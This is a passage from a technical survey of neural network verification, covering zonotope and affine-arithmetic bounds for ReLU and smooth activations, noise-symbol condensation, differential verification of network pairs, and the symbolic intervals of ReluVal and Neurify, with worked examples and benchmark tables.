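This example also shows that Trapiello and colleagues omit a condition when they list DeepZ's sigmoid and tanh slopes as the ones that minimise the error term. The slopes are optimal only when the range is required to be exact.

### The running example

For x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], the first-layer sums have the forms ε1 + ε2 and ε1 − ε2, each with range [−2, 2]. The ReLU formula gives λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and β = δ = 4/8 = 0.5. Each unit gets its own new symbol:

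ReLU(x1 + x2) = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε3

ReLU(x1 − x2) = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε4

Adding them cancels ε2, as on the shifted box, and gives

o = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4,

with range [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2] and the interval bound is [0, 4]. The zonotope improves the upper bound by 1 but worsens the lower bound by 1, so the total width is the same as with plain intervals.

Changing the slope does not remove this trade-off. If both units use a slope λ between 0 and 0.5, with the smallest sound error for that slope, the bound on o is [−2λ, 4 − 2λ], which always has width 4. The min-range choice, λ = 0, gives the interval bound [0, 4], and raising λ to 0.5 shifts it to [−1, 3]. With slopes above 0.5 the bound becomes [−2λ, 6λ], which is looser at both ends than [−1, 3]. The lower bound is therefore best at slope 0 and the upper bound at slope 0.5. The minimum-area rule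 is optimal for a single ReLU, but not for every quantity computed from it. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope instead, but rejected this because it would take too much computation.

Trapiello and colleagues reduce the error in another way, by replacing the line with a parabola. On [−1, 2], the best line for a ReLU has an error of 1/3, while the parabola 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125 has an error of 0.125. They prove that the error is at most 3/8 of the line's error whenever neither end of the range is more than twice as far from zero as the other. For the two units of the running example, their formula gives 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.125 with an error of 0.125 again. The sum of the two is

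o = 0.25 + ε1 + 0.5·ε1² + 0.5·ε2² + 0.125·ε3 + 0.125·ε4.

Its exact range is [−0.5, 2.5], which halves the excess at both ends. But the expression now contains squares, and each further layer multiplies such terms together. The number of terms grows quickly, so the verifier has to merge or drop some. Computing the range also takes more than adding absolute values. *Certified Polynomial Approximations for Interval Neural Networks* (2026) extends the Chebyshev criterion to polynomials that replace the smooth activations tanh and sigmoid in interval computations.

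### Keeping an interval alongside the zonotope

Both forms in the running example have a lower bound of −1, even though a ReLU never returns a negative number. A single ReLU with input range [−1, 1] shows why. The formula gives a slope of 0.5 and an offset and error of 0.25 each, so the output form is 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25·εnew, which has range [−0.5, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 1].

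The lower edge of the parallelogram causes the problem because it must pass through the origin and has a positive slope, so it is below zero for every negative input. In general, the form's range is [λl, u]. The upper bound is exact, and the lower bound is too low by twice the error.

These impossible negative values can cause further loss of precision in later layers. If the network applied another ReLU to o, that unit would be stable, because o is a sum of two non-negative numbers. But a verifier that uses only the form's range, [−1, 3], would treat the unit as unstable. It would use slope 0.75, add another noise symbol with coefficient 0.375, and obtain the range [−0.75, 3], even though the ReLU leaves o unchanged.

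De Figueiredo and Stolfi had already proposed a remedy, called "mixed IA/AA", in their 1997 monograph. The program computes an ordinary interval for each quantity alongside its affine form. Both enclosures are sound, so the true value lies in their intersection. Rump and Kashiwagi, who build this into INTLAB, note that Stolfi's software lacks it.

Storing an interval alongside each affine form helps when computing 1/x² for x = 2 + ε1, where x lies in [1, 3]. The standard affine product of x with itself is 4 + 4·ε1 + ε2, whose range [−1, 9] contains zero, so the division fails. Interval arithmetic, which affine arithmetic was meant to improve on, gives the tighter range [1, 9]. A program that also stores this interval can fit a line to the reciprocal over [1, 9] and continue.

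In the running example, the combination works as follows.

| Quantity | Affine form | Range of the form | Interval | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε3 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε4 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| o | 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4 | [−1, 3] | [0, 4] | [0, 3] |

The interval supplies the lower bound of [0, 3] and the zonotope supplies the upper bound. The affine form does not change, so the verifier has to carry the interval forward separately. It could then treat a further ReLU applied to o as stable and copy o's form.

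Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, prove a version of this for neural networks. If a box excludes part of a zonotope, there is a sound ReLU step whose output zonotope is strictly smaller than DeepZ's. How much this helps depends on the box, and they report only very minor improvements from boxes computed by interval bound propagation. This is plausible because those boxes soon become very wide in deeper layers.

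Tighter boxes help more. On a handwritten-digit classifier, Jordan and colleagues used zonotopes as the starting point for further optimisation of the output's lower bound, where higher is tighter. The first stage reached −16.52 with zonotopes alone and −13.02 with added boxes from a separate optimisation method. By the last stage the gap had narrowed, with bounds of −5.63 and −4.47 respectively. The added boxes lengthened the first stage from 6.0 to 11.3 seconds but shortened the whole run from 169 to 107 seconds.

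### The earlier method: cut the zonotope and join the pieces

AI2, DeepZ's predecessor, used no line. For each neuron in turn, it split the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is non-negative and a part where it is negative. It left the first part unchanged, set the neuron to zero in the second, and joined the two.

This loses precision in two steps, although it sounds more exact than a line with an error band. A zonotope cut by a plane is generally no longer a zonotope, so AI2 had to enclose each piece in a new one, for example by narrowing the ranges of individual noise symbols. The join then added more points that no input can reach.

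A neuron with the form 0.5·ε1 + ε2 − 0.5·ε3 has range [−2, 2]. To cut this range at zero and keep the non-negative part, AI2 can restrict ε2 to [0, 1]. The restricted form has range [−1, 2], which still includes negative values. DeepZ's line gives the same range without a cut or a join.

AI2 could also postpone the join by keeping several zonotopes at once. This let it prove stronger properties, but each extra zonotope took more computation. Singh and colleagues describe AI2's ReLU step as slow and imprecise, mainly because of the join. Their own rule changes only the form of the neuron it is applied to, and its running time is proportional to the number of noise symbols. It also handles each neuron independently, so a program can process a whole layer in parallel.

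### How DeepZ performed in 2018

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on classifiers for the standard image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), using the first 100 test images from each. For each image, they tried to prove that the classification stays the same when every pixel changes by at most ε, with a limit of 10 minutes per attempt.

"Fast and Effective Robustness Certification" compared DeepZ with other verifiers, including AI2 and Fast-Lin, on a fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units, for ε between 0.005 and 0.03. Fast-Lin encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input. DeepZ proved the same share of properties as Fast-Lin, because both methods enclose each unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines, and it was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 proved clearly fewer properties and took longer than either. Unlike Fast-Lin,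 DeepZ also accounts for floating-point rounding errors.

A fourth verifier, based on optimisation duality, always timed out. The referee who had asked about the triangle objected that Singh and colleagues had run only the slow variant of this verifier, and that a variant using interval bounds would probably have been much faster. The referee also asked for a fuller comparison with Fast-Lin, because it is so similar to Singh and colleagues' method for ReLU networks.

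The best-known results come from much larger networks.

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | ε | Properties proved | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 |
| MNIST | Residual | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 |
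| CIFAR10 | Convolutional | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 |

The running time grows with ε because a larger input region makes more ReLU units unstable, and each unstable unit adds a noise symbol to the affine forms in all later layers. Sigmoid and tanh units always add a noise symbol, so the running time of networks that use them hardly depends on ε.

All the networks in the table had been trained with DiffAI, which computes abstract-interpretation bounds during training and trains the network to keep them tight. As the same referee noted, training networks to be verifiable was already well known to make them much easier to verify. The 97% at ε = 0.1 therefore shows that the verification method scales to 88,500 units, but not that it would reach as high a rate on an arbitrary network of that size.

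The fully connected CIFAR10 networks trained against simulated attacks were not significantly easier to verify than the undefended one. This kind of training does not directly tighten the verifier's bounds. On a smaller convolutional CIFAR10 network trained with DiffAI, by contrast, DeepZ proved 75% of the properties at ε = 0.01.

Results for the smooth activations varied even more. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 hidden units, DeepZ proved 82% of the properties at ε = 0.1 with sigmoid units, but only 33% with tanh units. The tanh network may be less robust, or DeepZ's bounds for tanh may be looser. Another referee suggested attacking the networks as well, to tell these explanations apart. A successful attack shows that a property is false, so only the properties neither proved by DeepZ nor disproved by an attack would remain in doubt.

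## Managing noise symbols within one network and across two

Every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol, which the verifier must propagate through all later layers. The running example gains only two symbols this way, but a network the size of DeepZ's largest test case, with 88,500 hidden units, can gain tens of thousands. Verifiers can merge symbols to reduce computation, but merging loses some of the cancellation that makes affine arithmetic useful. Comparing two networks creates the opposite problem, because nearly identical errors in the two networks have separate symbols and so do not cancel.

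### What each symbol costs

Each noise symbol has its own column in the coefficient matrix, so applying a weight layer with m symbols takes about m times as much arithmetic as an ordinary evaluation.

Sharp and Jacobson (2022), in *Spelunking the Deep*, give the example of an eight-layer network with 32 neurons per layer. The seven rounds of activations before the last layer each add 32 symbols, so the verifier then has to multiply 224 coefficient vectors instead of one vector of values. Earlier layers carry fewer symbols, and the average is about half as many. Sharp and Jacobson measured a slowdown of roughly 95 times on networks of about this size.

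If every neuron is unstable, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the total work, because it also doubles the average number of symbols per layer.

### Condensation and what it destroys

The classical remedy is condensation, which replaces several noise symbols by one new symbol whose weight is the sum of their absolute weights. If D is the set of symbols to merge, the form q = c + a1·ε1 + … + an·εn becomes

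condense(q, D) = c + (the sum of ai·εi over all i not in D) + (the sum of |ai| over all i in D)·εnew.

The condensed form has the same range as the original, because the range depends only on the central value and the sum of the absolute weights. The loss of precision appears later, when an operation combines two condensed forms.

For the shifted box in the running example, the two first-layer sums are 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 + ε2 and 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 − ε2. Adding them cancels ε2 and gives the exact range [4, 6]. If the verifier condenses ε2 before adding, each neuron needs its own new symbol, because the merged terms need not vary together. The forms become 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 + ε3 and 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 + ε4, and their sum is 5 + ε1 + ε3 + ε4, with range [2, 8], which is the plain interval bound.

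If ε1 is condensed instead, the sum is 5 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4, which still has the range [4, 6] because the two ε1 terms had the same sign and would not have cancelled. How much condensing a symbol widens the bounds therefore depends on what later layers do with it, which cannot be determined from its weight alone.

Sharp and Jacobson store the condensed part of each neuron as a single number and do not allow these numbers to cancel. At the next weight layer, they multiply the numbers by the absolute values of the weights, as in interval arithmetic. The rest of the computation remains affine.

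Repeated condensation also brings back the wrapping effect. Shared symbols carried the rotating map from (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) through 20 layers without loss. But if the verifier condenses each neuron to a single symbol after every layer, the forms ε1 + ε2 and ε1 − ε2 become 2·ε3 and 2·ε4, and the next layer's range is [−4, 4] instead of [−2, 2]. After 20 layers the bounds are again 1,024 times too wide. Condensing only after every second layer loses no precision, because the exact forms at those points, such as 2·ε1 and 2·ε2, already have one symbol each.

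### Order reduction in reachability analysis

Control engineers face the same trade-off in reachability analysis, which computes every state that a dynamical system can reach over time. The analysis propagates a zonotope through each time step, adding symbols for the approximation errors. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, point out that the amount of computation zonotope algorithms need depends strongly on the order, the number of symbols per dimension. Analysts therefore replace a high-order zonotope with a slightly larger one of lower order.

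Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, divide the common methods for reducing the number of noise symbols into boxing and absorption. A boxing method, such as Girard's (2005), encloses the contribution of the surplus symbols in an axis-aligned box, which is condensation with one new symbol per dimension. The new symbols have their own columns, so they can still cancel in later steps, unlike Sharp and Jacobson's stored numbers. Combastel's variant boxes the symbols with the shortest columns, and another variant aligns the box with the main directions of the surplus.

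Absorption, which Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to Scott, creates no new symbols. It picks as many columns as there are dimensions, writes each surplus column as a combination of them, and lengthens the chosen columns enough to cover the surplus.

A two-dimensional example shows when each method works well. Suppose the zonotope has the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which span a tilted square. A surplus column (0.5, 0.5) is half of the first column, so absorption lengthens that column by half and loses nothing, while boxing would add a small upright square. A surplus column (0.5, 0) already lies along an axis, so boxing is exact, while absorption has to lengthen both tilted columns.

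Their method, RAZeR, chooses between the two for each symbol by looking one step ahead. If g is a symbol's column and M is the matrix of the next linear step, they define the cost of boxing as

‖ |M|·|g| ‖ − ‖ M·g ‖,

where |M| and |g| contain absolute values and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first term is the symbol's contribution to the interval widths after the step if the method boxes it now, and the second is its contribution if the method keeps it.

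For the rotating map, the column after the first layer is (1, 1), which gives 4 − 2 = 2, so boxing loses precision. After the second layer the column is (2, 0), which gives 4 − 4 = 0. The formula shows which layers could be condensed without losing precision.

On eleven scenarios with nonlinear dynamics, RAZeR gave tighter results than the best of four fixed methods in almost every case, for about 10% more running time. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, where Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that the predicted next step was inaccurate. A network verifier would not need to predict the next step, because it already has the exact weight matrix. They name neural network verification as a suitable application, but they tested RAZeR only on dynamical systems.

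### Which symbols to keep: the neural surface study

Sharp and Jacobson compared condensation policies on actual networks, though for computer graphics rather than safety. Their networks were neural implicit surfaces, which take a point in space and return a number whose sign indicates whether the point is inside or outside a shape. The surface is where the output is zero. If a sound bound shows that the output stays positive or negative throughout a region, the region contains no part of the surface and a program can skip it. Comba and Stolfi had used affine arithmetic for the same purpose in 1993, with explicit formulas instead of networks.

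They tested four policies:

- Affine-full keeps every symbol.
- Affine-fixed keeps only the symbols of the original input region and condenses every approximation error at once.
- Affine-truncate keeps a set number of symbols with the largest weights.
- Affine-append keeps a set number of the largest new symbols after each activation layer and condenses the other new ones.

For comparison they added plain intervals and a slope-interval method, which bounds how fast the network's output can change.

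For each of the ten test shapes, they trained networks of 7,553 parameters with two activation functions and two training objectives. They sampled 10,000 random regions per surface, either line segments or three-dimensional boxes, and recorded the largest region size at which a method could determine the sign for at least half of them. They also timed ray casting for a 256 by 256 pixel image, where the program follows each ray in steps and uses the bounds to check that no step crosses the surface.

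| Method | Time per segment | Segment length | Time per box | Box volume (thousandths) | Ray-casting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2.4 | 0.011 | 2.3 | under 0.001 | 34.3 |
| Affine-full | 95.3 | 0.821 | 96.4 | 3.499 | 8.4 |
| Affine-fixed | 4.7 | 0.306 | 6.7 | 0.267 | 1.0 |
| Affine-truncate | 70.9 | 0.513 | 69.0 | 0.906 | 9.7 |
| Affine-append | 29.3 | 0.351 | 31.0 | 0.664 | 58.3 |
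| Slope interval | 3.8 | 0.165 | 8.6 | 0.042 | 2.2 |

The times per region are multiples of the time of one ordinary network evaluation, and the ray-casting times are multiples of the fastest method's time. Plain intervals took the least time per region but were almost useless, since they could determine the sign only for tiny regions.

Affine-fixed was the fastest at ray casting because it needs so little computation per segment. A segment needs only one input symbol, for the distance along the ray. Affine-full handles segments 2.7 times as long, but each takes 20 times as much computation. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives an estimated slowdown of about 7.6 times, close to the measured 8.4. Affine-append was far slower at ray casting than the same calculation predicts from its region sizes.

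In three dimensions, affine-full can handle a box with sides about 2.4 times as long as affine-fixed can. This gain is similar to the one on segments, but it makes the box's volume 13 times as large. Affine-full also takes about 14 times as much computation, so the two policies cover nearly the same volume per unit of time. When Sharp and Jacobson searched three-dimensional space, they were surprised to find affine-full generally the most effective, which they attribute to its tight bounds leaving a much smaller part of space to explore. For one shape, they built a complete map of the surface's location in 0.61 seconds, whereas sampling the network on a grid of the same resolution would have needed 5.3 billion evaluations and 193 seconds.

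Affine-truncate took only about a quarter less time than affine-full. Choosing the largest weights requires sorting, and graphics processors handle large, regular matrix products much better than sorting and irregular memory access. Sharp and Jacobson recommend truncation mainly for networks with more than about 1,000 activations, where keeping every symbol becomes impractical.

### Limiting symbols in larger networks

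Their test networks are small by the standards of verification, and a verifier for larger ones usually needs to limit the number of noise symbols. PyRAT merges symbols to keep their number within a set maximum. Lemesle and colleagues offer several heuristics for choosing which symbols to merge, including a criterion by Kashiwagi, and let the user tune the reduction to the network. Merging keeps the bounds sound but makes them less precise.

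Merging neurons is an alternative to merging symbols. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how CORA, a toolbox for computing with sets such as zonotopes, combines neurons in the same layer that have similar bounds. This produces a smaller network whose constants are intervals wide enough to cover the difference from the original. With fewer neurons, the coefficient matrix has fewer rows and the analysis introduces fewer new symbols.

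A verifier can sometimes avoid creating a symbol. In a quantized network, which uses low-precision integers, each neuron rounds its value to a whole number and then clamps it to an allowed range. Handling these operations separately adds two symbols per neuron. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) enclose the step function that the two operations form together in a single band, which halves the number of symbols and tightens the bounds.

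An experiment in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) indicates how much precision can be lost by reducing a zonotope to fewer noise symbols. It uses eight-layer networks that predict the next state of a physical system, such as a pendulum, and feeds each output zonotope back in as the next input. Girard's method reduces the zonotope after every time step. Raising the permitted order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure after 20 time steps about ten times smaller, with nearly all of the gain reached by order 100. The remaining excess presumably comes from the activation functions, and keeping more symbols does not remove it.

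### Why two copies of a network do not cancel

Condensation discards dependencies that the verifier had recorded, but affine arithmetic also leaves some dependencies unrecorded. It treats each new error symbol as independent of the inputs, even though the symbol is a function of them.

For a ReLU on [−1, 1], the Chebyshev line gives the form 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25·ε3. This equals ReLU(x) when ε3 = 2|x| − 1. The input therefore determines the error completely, but the affine form cannot express this dependence.

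Within one network the omission often does little harm, because everything computed from that neuron shares ε3. If y = ReLU(x), for example, then y − y is exactly 0. But if a second network contains the same neuron and receives the same x, a separate analysis gives that neuron the form 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25·ε4. Subtracting the two forms cancels the terms in x but not the errors, which leaves 0.25·ε3 − 0.25·ε4. This has range [−0.5, 0.5], although the true difference is 0.

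Using the same symbol in both networks would solve the problem only if the neurons were identical. If the second neuron computes ReLU(x + 0.1), its error is a different function of x, so a shared symbol would make the bound unsound.

This matters when engineers prune a network's connections or round its weights, then want a proof that the smaller version still behaves like the original. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested existing verifiers by joining two identical networks into one that computes f(x) − f(x) and trying to prove with each tool that the output stays close to 0. DeepPoly could not prove this no matter how long it ran. ReluVal, which tracks bounds as linear expressions in the inputs but switches to plain numbers at unstable neurons, ran for several hours without finishing. ReluDiff, their own tool for such comparisons, took less than a second.

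A small two-input network shows the effect when the copies differ slightly. Paulsen and colleagues rounded its weights to whole numbers and bounded the change in its output. Subtracting ReluVal's separate output ranges gave [−25.76, 22.93], and running ReluVal on the joined network gave [−21.36, 19.13]. ReluDiff's first pass gave [−0.53, 6.81].

### Propagating the difference itself

ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and carries a bound on their difference from layer to layer. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) brought this idea to affine arithmetic with differential zonotopes. The method propagates three zonotopes, one for each network and one for the difference between them. The difference starts at exactly 0 because both networks receive the same input.

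For a weight layer, let x and y be the inputs to the layer in the two networks, with weights W1 and W2 and constants b1 and b2. The difference between the outputs is

(W1x + b1) − (W2y + b2) = W1(x − y) + (W1 − W2)y + (b1 − b2).

One part of the right-hand side comes from the accumulated difference x − y, and another comes from the change in the weights and constants. If the networks are identical and the accumulated difference is 0, it stays 0.

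At a ReLU layer, each neuron of a pair is always positive, always negative or unstable, which makes nine cases. Six need no symbols beyond those the separate analyses created. For example, if one neuron is always negative, it outputs 0, so the difference is the other neuron's output, up to sign.

The most important remaining case is when both neurons are unstable. Let d = x − y. A ReLU never changes faster than its input, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) lies between 0 and d. Teuber and colleagues enclose this region in a band whose error is half the largest possible size of d. This error depends on how far apart the two neurons can be, whereas analyzing them separately gives an error that depends on how widely each can vary.

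For x in [−1, 1], the true difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.1x) lies in [−0.1, 0]. The separate affine forms are 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25·ε3 and 0.55x + 0.275 + 0.275·ε4, and subtracting them gives the range [−0.6, 0.55]. The differential method starts from d = −0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and returns 0.5d with an error of up to 0.05. The resulting range is [−0.1, 0.1], less than a fifth as wide as the range from subtraction.

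Differential zonotope analysis needs more noise symbols than analyzing each network separately, because the difference zonotope includes the symbols of both networks and adds its own. When the networks are similar, the gain in precision easily outweighs the burden of the extra symbols. On one set of pruned digit classifiers, the tool VeryDiff certified 1,430% more cases with differential zonotopes than without them.

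### Which comparisons benefit

The 1,430% figure is for ε-equivalence, which means that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. A bound on the difference can be compared directly with that tolerance.

For classifiers, a more natural requirement is that both networks always choose the same class, which Teuber and colleagues call Top-1 equivalence. Differential zonotopes did not help verify this property, and even slowed the tool down. Suppose the original network scores class k above class j by some margin, and the difference zonotope shows that the margin changes by at most 1 in the other network. If the original margin is only known to be above 0, the new margin may be close to −1, so the other network may choose j. The difference bound is useful only if the original margin is known to exceed 1. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits differential verification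 whatever kind of set it uses.

They therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. Classifiers commonly convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the top class has probability at least δ, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). This margin is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and about 4.6 for δ = 0.99. The two networks then agree wherever the difference bound is smaller than the margin.

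The table shows VeryDiff alongside the strongest other tool in each comparison. ACAS Xu is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and the LHC networks classify particle jets at CERN's collider. NeuroDiff is the successor to ReluDiff.

| Benchmark | Property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the other tool | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ε-equivalence | 150 | 121 (α,β-CROWN) | 15.4 |
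| MNIST | ε-equivalence | 352 | 175 (α,β-CROWN) | 516.9 |
| ACAS Xu | ε-equivalence, NeuroDiff's version | 169 | 121 (NeuroDiff) | 43.1 |
| MNIST | ε-equivalence, NeuroDiff's version | 457 | 410 (NeuroDiff) | 4.5 |
| LHC | Same class where confident | 77 | 18 (α,β-CROWN) | 324.5 |

Teuber and colleagues caution that the MNIST speedup over α,β-CROWN may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time on MNIST refining neuron bounds. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 against 62. The advantage of differential zonotopes may shrink as the weights of the two networks differ more.

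### Two nearby inputs to one network

The same technique can compare two runs of a single network on slightly different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove global robustness, which concerns every pair of nearby inputs in the input region rather than the neighbourhood of one image.

They illustrate the loss of cancellation on this section's running example, o = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [0, 1], where only the second ReLU is unstable. They bound the difference between two separately analysed copies by [−1, 1], while the differential zonotope gives exactly [0, 0]. However, they give the new noise symbol a weight of 0.5, whereas DeepZ's formula gives 0.25, so the bound for separate copies should be [−0.5, 0.5], as in the single-ReLU case above.

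With two different inputs, the difference no longer starts at 0, and the initial forms need care. Suppose both inputs x and y lie in [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. If they share one symbol, their forms are always equal, and the analysis unsoundly ignores every pair of different inputs. With entirely separate symbols, the forms allow differences of up to 1. Writing y as x plus an extra symbol lets y range over [−0.1, 1.1], which is too wide. Athavale and colleagues instead use

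x = 0.5 + 0.45·ε1 + 0.05·ε2

y = 0.5 + 0.45·ε1 + 0.05·ε3.

The shared symbol ε1 places the pair within the region, and ε2 and ε3 move each input separately by up to 0.05. This construction has been proved, using a proof assistant, to cover exactly the allowed pairs.

Some pairs of nearby inputs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so no useful classifier can give both inputs the same class in every pair. The property therefore again involves confidence. The stricter version requires agreement whenever the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs, and the weaker version only when it is confident about both.

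The previous tool for this task handled networks with at most 15 ReLU units. TwoSafe proved the results below for inputs that differ by at most 0.001 in each coordinate. HAR is a network that recognises human activities from sensor data, and Law predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Lowest confidence proved, strict version | Time in seconds | Lowest confidence proved, weaker version | Time in seconds |
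|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| LHC | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 58 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 6,742 | 0.6 | 6,914 |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 11 |

On the three larger networks, the earlier tool ran out of time, ran out of memory, or reported false counterexamples. The largest network was among the quickest for TwoSafe, so size alone does not explain its running times. That network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, and it is much shallower than the ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers.

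Analyzing the two networks separately can still be competitive. Debbas and colleagues bound the error caused by quantization by propagating one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtracting them. On ACAS Xu, this was nearly 300 times faster on average than the symbolic differential analysis in QEBVerif, a verifier built for quantized networks, and still gave usable bounds. When they added linear constraints to exclude impossible ReLU outputs, the error bounds were 70–85% narrower than QEBVerif's on the two smallest input regions, and the analysis took 65–80% less time. On larger regions, QEBVerif's differential bounds were tighter because larger regions make more neurons unstable, so more errors fail to cancel in a separate analysis.

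## Using separate lower and upper linear bounds

An affine form encloses an unstable ReLU in a band with parallel edges. In the running example, this lowered the zonotope's lower bound to −1, although o is never negative. Linear-bound verifiers instead enclose each neuron between a lower and an upper linear function whose slopes can differ, so the lower bound on a ReLU can be 0 while the upper bound still depends on the input. But the neuron then has no noise symbol for its own error, so the verifier needs another way to let errors cancel.

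### Two classical precedents

Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic of 1975 already placed quantities between two lines by using interval coefficients. If x is positive, [0.4, 0.6]·x lies between 0.4x and 0.6x. In the 1990s, Jeff Tupper came closer to the modern form in his work on graphing equations by replacing the two numbers at the ends of an interval with two linear functions.

The neural network papers seem to have rediscovered the idea. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced the verifier ReluVal and described its symbolic intervals as a core contribution. It cites several works by Moore, and de Figueiredo and Stolfi on affine arithmetic as a reference for the dependency problem, but neither Hansen nor Tupper. The same group introduced its next verifier, Neurify, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural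 Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), whose only classical reference is a textbook on interval analysis. Singh and colleagues came to DeepPoly from program analysis and describe it as a combination of polyhedra and intervals. Nothing in these papers suggests that the idea came directly from the earlier work, though a missing citation does not prove independent discovery.

### Symbolic intervals in ReluVal

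For each neuron, ReluVal stores two linear functions of the network's inputs, a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, in [4, 6], and the intruder's angle of approach y, in [1, 5]. Two hidden ReLU units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output is at most 20.

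Interval arithmetic bounds the hidden units by [11, 27] and [5, 11], and subtracting gives [0, 22]. The upper bound is too high to prove the property. Reaching 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 in one unit and x = 4 and y = 1 in the other. ReluVal instead keeps the hidden units as expressions in x and y. Both expressions are positive throughout the box, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and subtracting them gives x + 2y, which has the exact range [6, 16].

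At a weight layer, ReluVal builds a neuron's upper expression from the upper expressions of inputs with positive weights and the lower expressions of inputs with negative weights. It does the reverse for the lower expression. As long as every ReLU is stable, the two expressions stay identical and the bounds are exact.

ReluVal loses most of this information at an unstable ReLU. It sets the lower expression to 0 and replaces the upper expression with its maximum, a constant, unless the upper expression is positive over the whole region. In the running example, both hidden units therefore become [0, 2] on the original box, and their sum is [0, 4], the same as the plain interval bound. On the shifted box, both units are stable, and ReluVal returns the exact range [4, 6].

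Replacing expressions with constants ensures that ReluVal's bounds are never wider than plain interval bounds, as Wang and colleagues show. Zonotopes don't guarantee this at both ends of the range. In their tests, symbolic intervals removed about 86% of the overestimation of plain intervals. If a property remains unproved, ReluVal bisects the input box and tries again.

### Parallel lines in Neurify

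Neurify keeps the two expressions but treats unstable units more carefully. If a unit's input z has range [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and λ = u/(u − l), Neurify uses

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l).

These two lines are the lower and upper edges of DeepZ's parallelogram. Each is at most −ul/(u − l) from the ReLU, whereas ReluVal's constant upper bound can be as far as u from it.

Wang and colleagues prove that no other line on the same side has a smaller maximum error. A sound upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. The chord joining (l, 0) and (u, u) has height −ul/(u − l) at z = 0, so the line must be at least that high there. Since the ReLU is 0 at that point, the line's maximum error is at least −ul/(u − l). A sound lower line must be at or below 0 at z = 0, which forces it to fall below the ReLU by at least −ul/(u − l) at either l or u. The proof treats the two sides separately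 and arrives at the Chebyshev approximation that DeepZ uses.

Deeper in the network, the lower and upper expressions for z differ, and Neurify computes a separate range and slope for each. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so the ReLU of a lower bound on z is a lower bound on ReLU(z). The lower expression may have a much smaller positive range than the upper one, and a single slope computed from the combined range would leave a larger error in both bounds.

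On three handwritten-digit classifiers, Neurify's relaxation roughly halved the average width of the output ranges compared with plain intervals. The average fell from 111.87 to 52.22 on a network with 48 ReLUs, and from 1,271 to 624 on one with two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Wang and colleagues report that the parallel lines removed 59.64% more overestimation error on average than ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

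### What a pair of expressions cannot cancel

Both tools propagate their expressions forward, from the inputs to the outputs. A neuron's bounds reach later layers as expressions in the inputs alone, so it is no longer possible to identify which part of them came from which ReLU's error.

A single neuron shows the effect. Let y = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and compute y − y, which is always 0. Neurify's lines give 0.5x ≤ y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. The forward rule computes the lower bound on the difference by subtracting the upper expression from the lower one, which gives −0.5. The reverse subtraction gives an upper bound of 0.5, so the result is [−0.5, 0.5].

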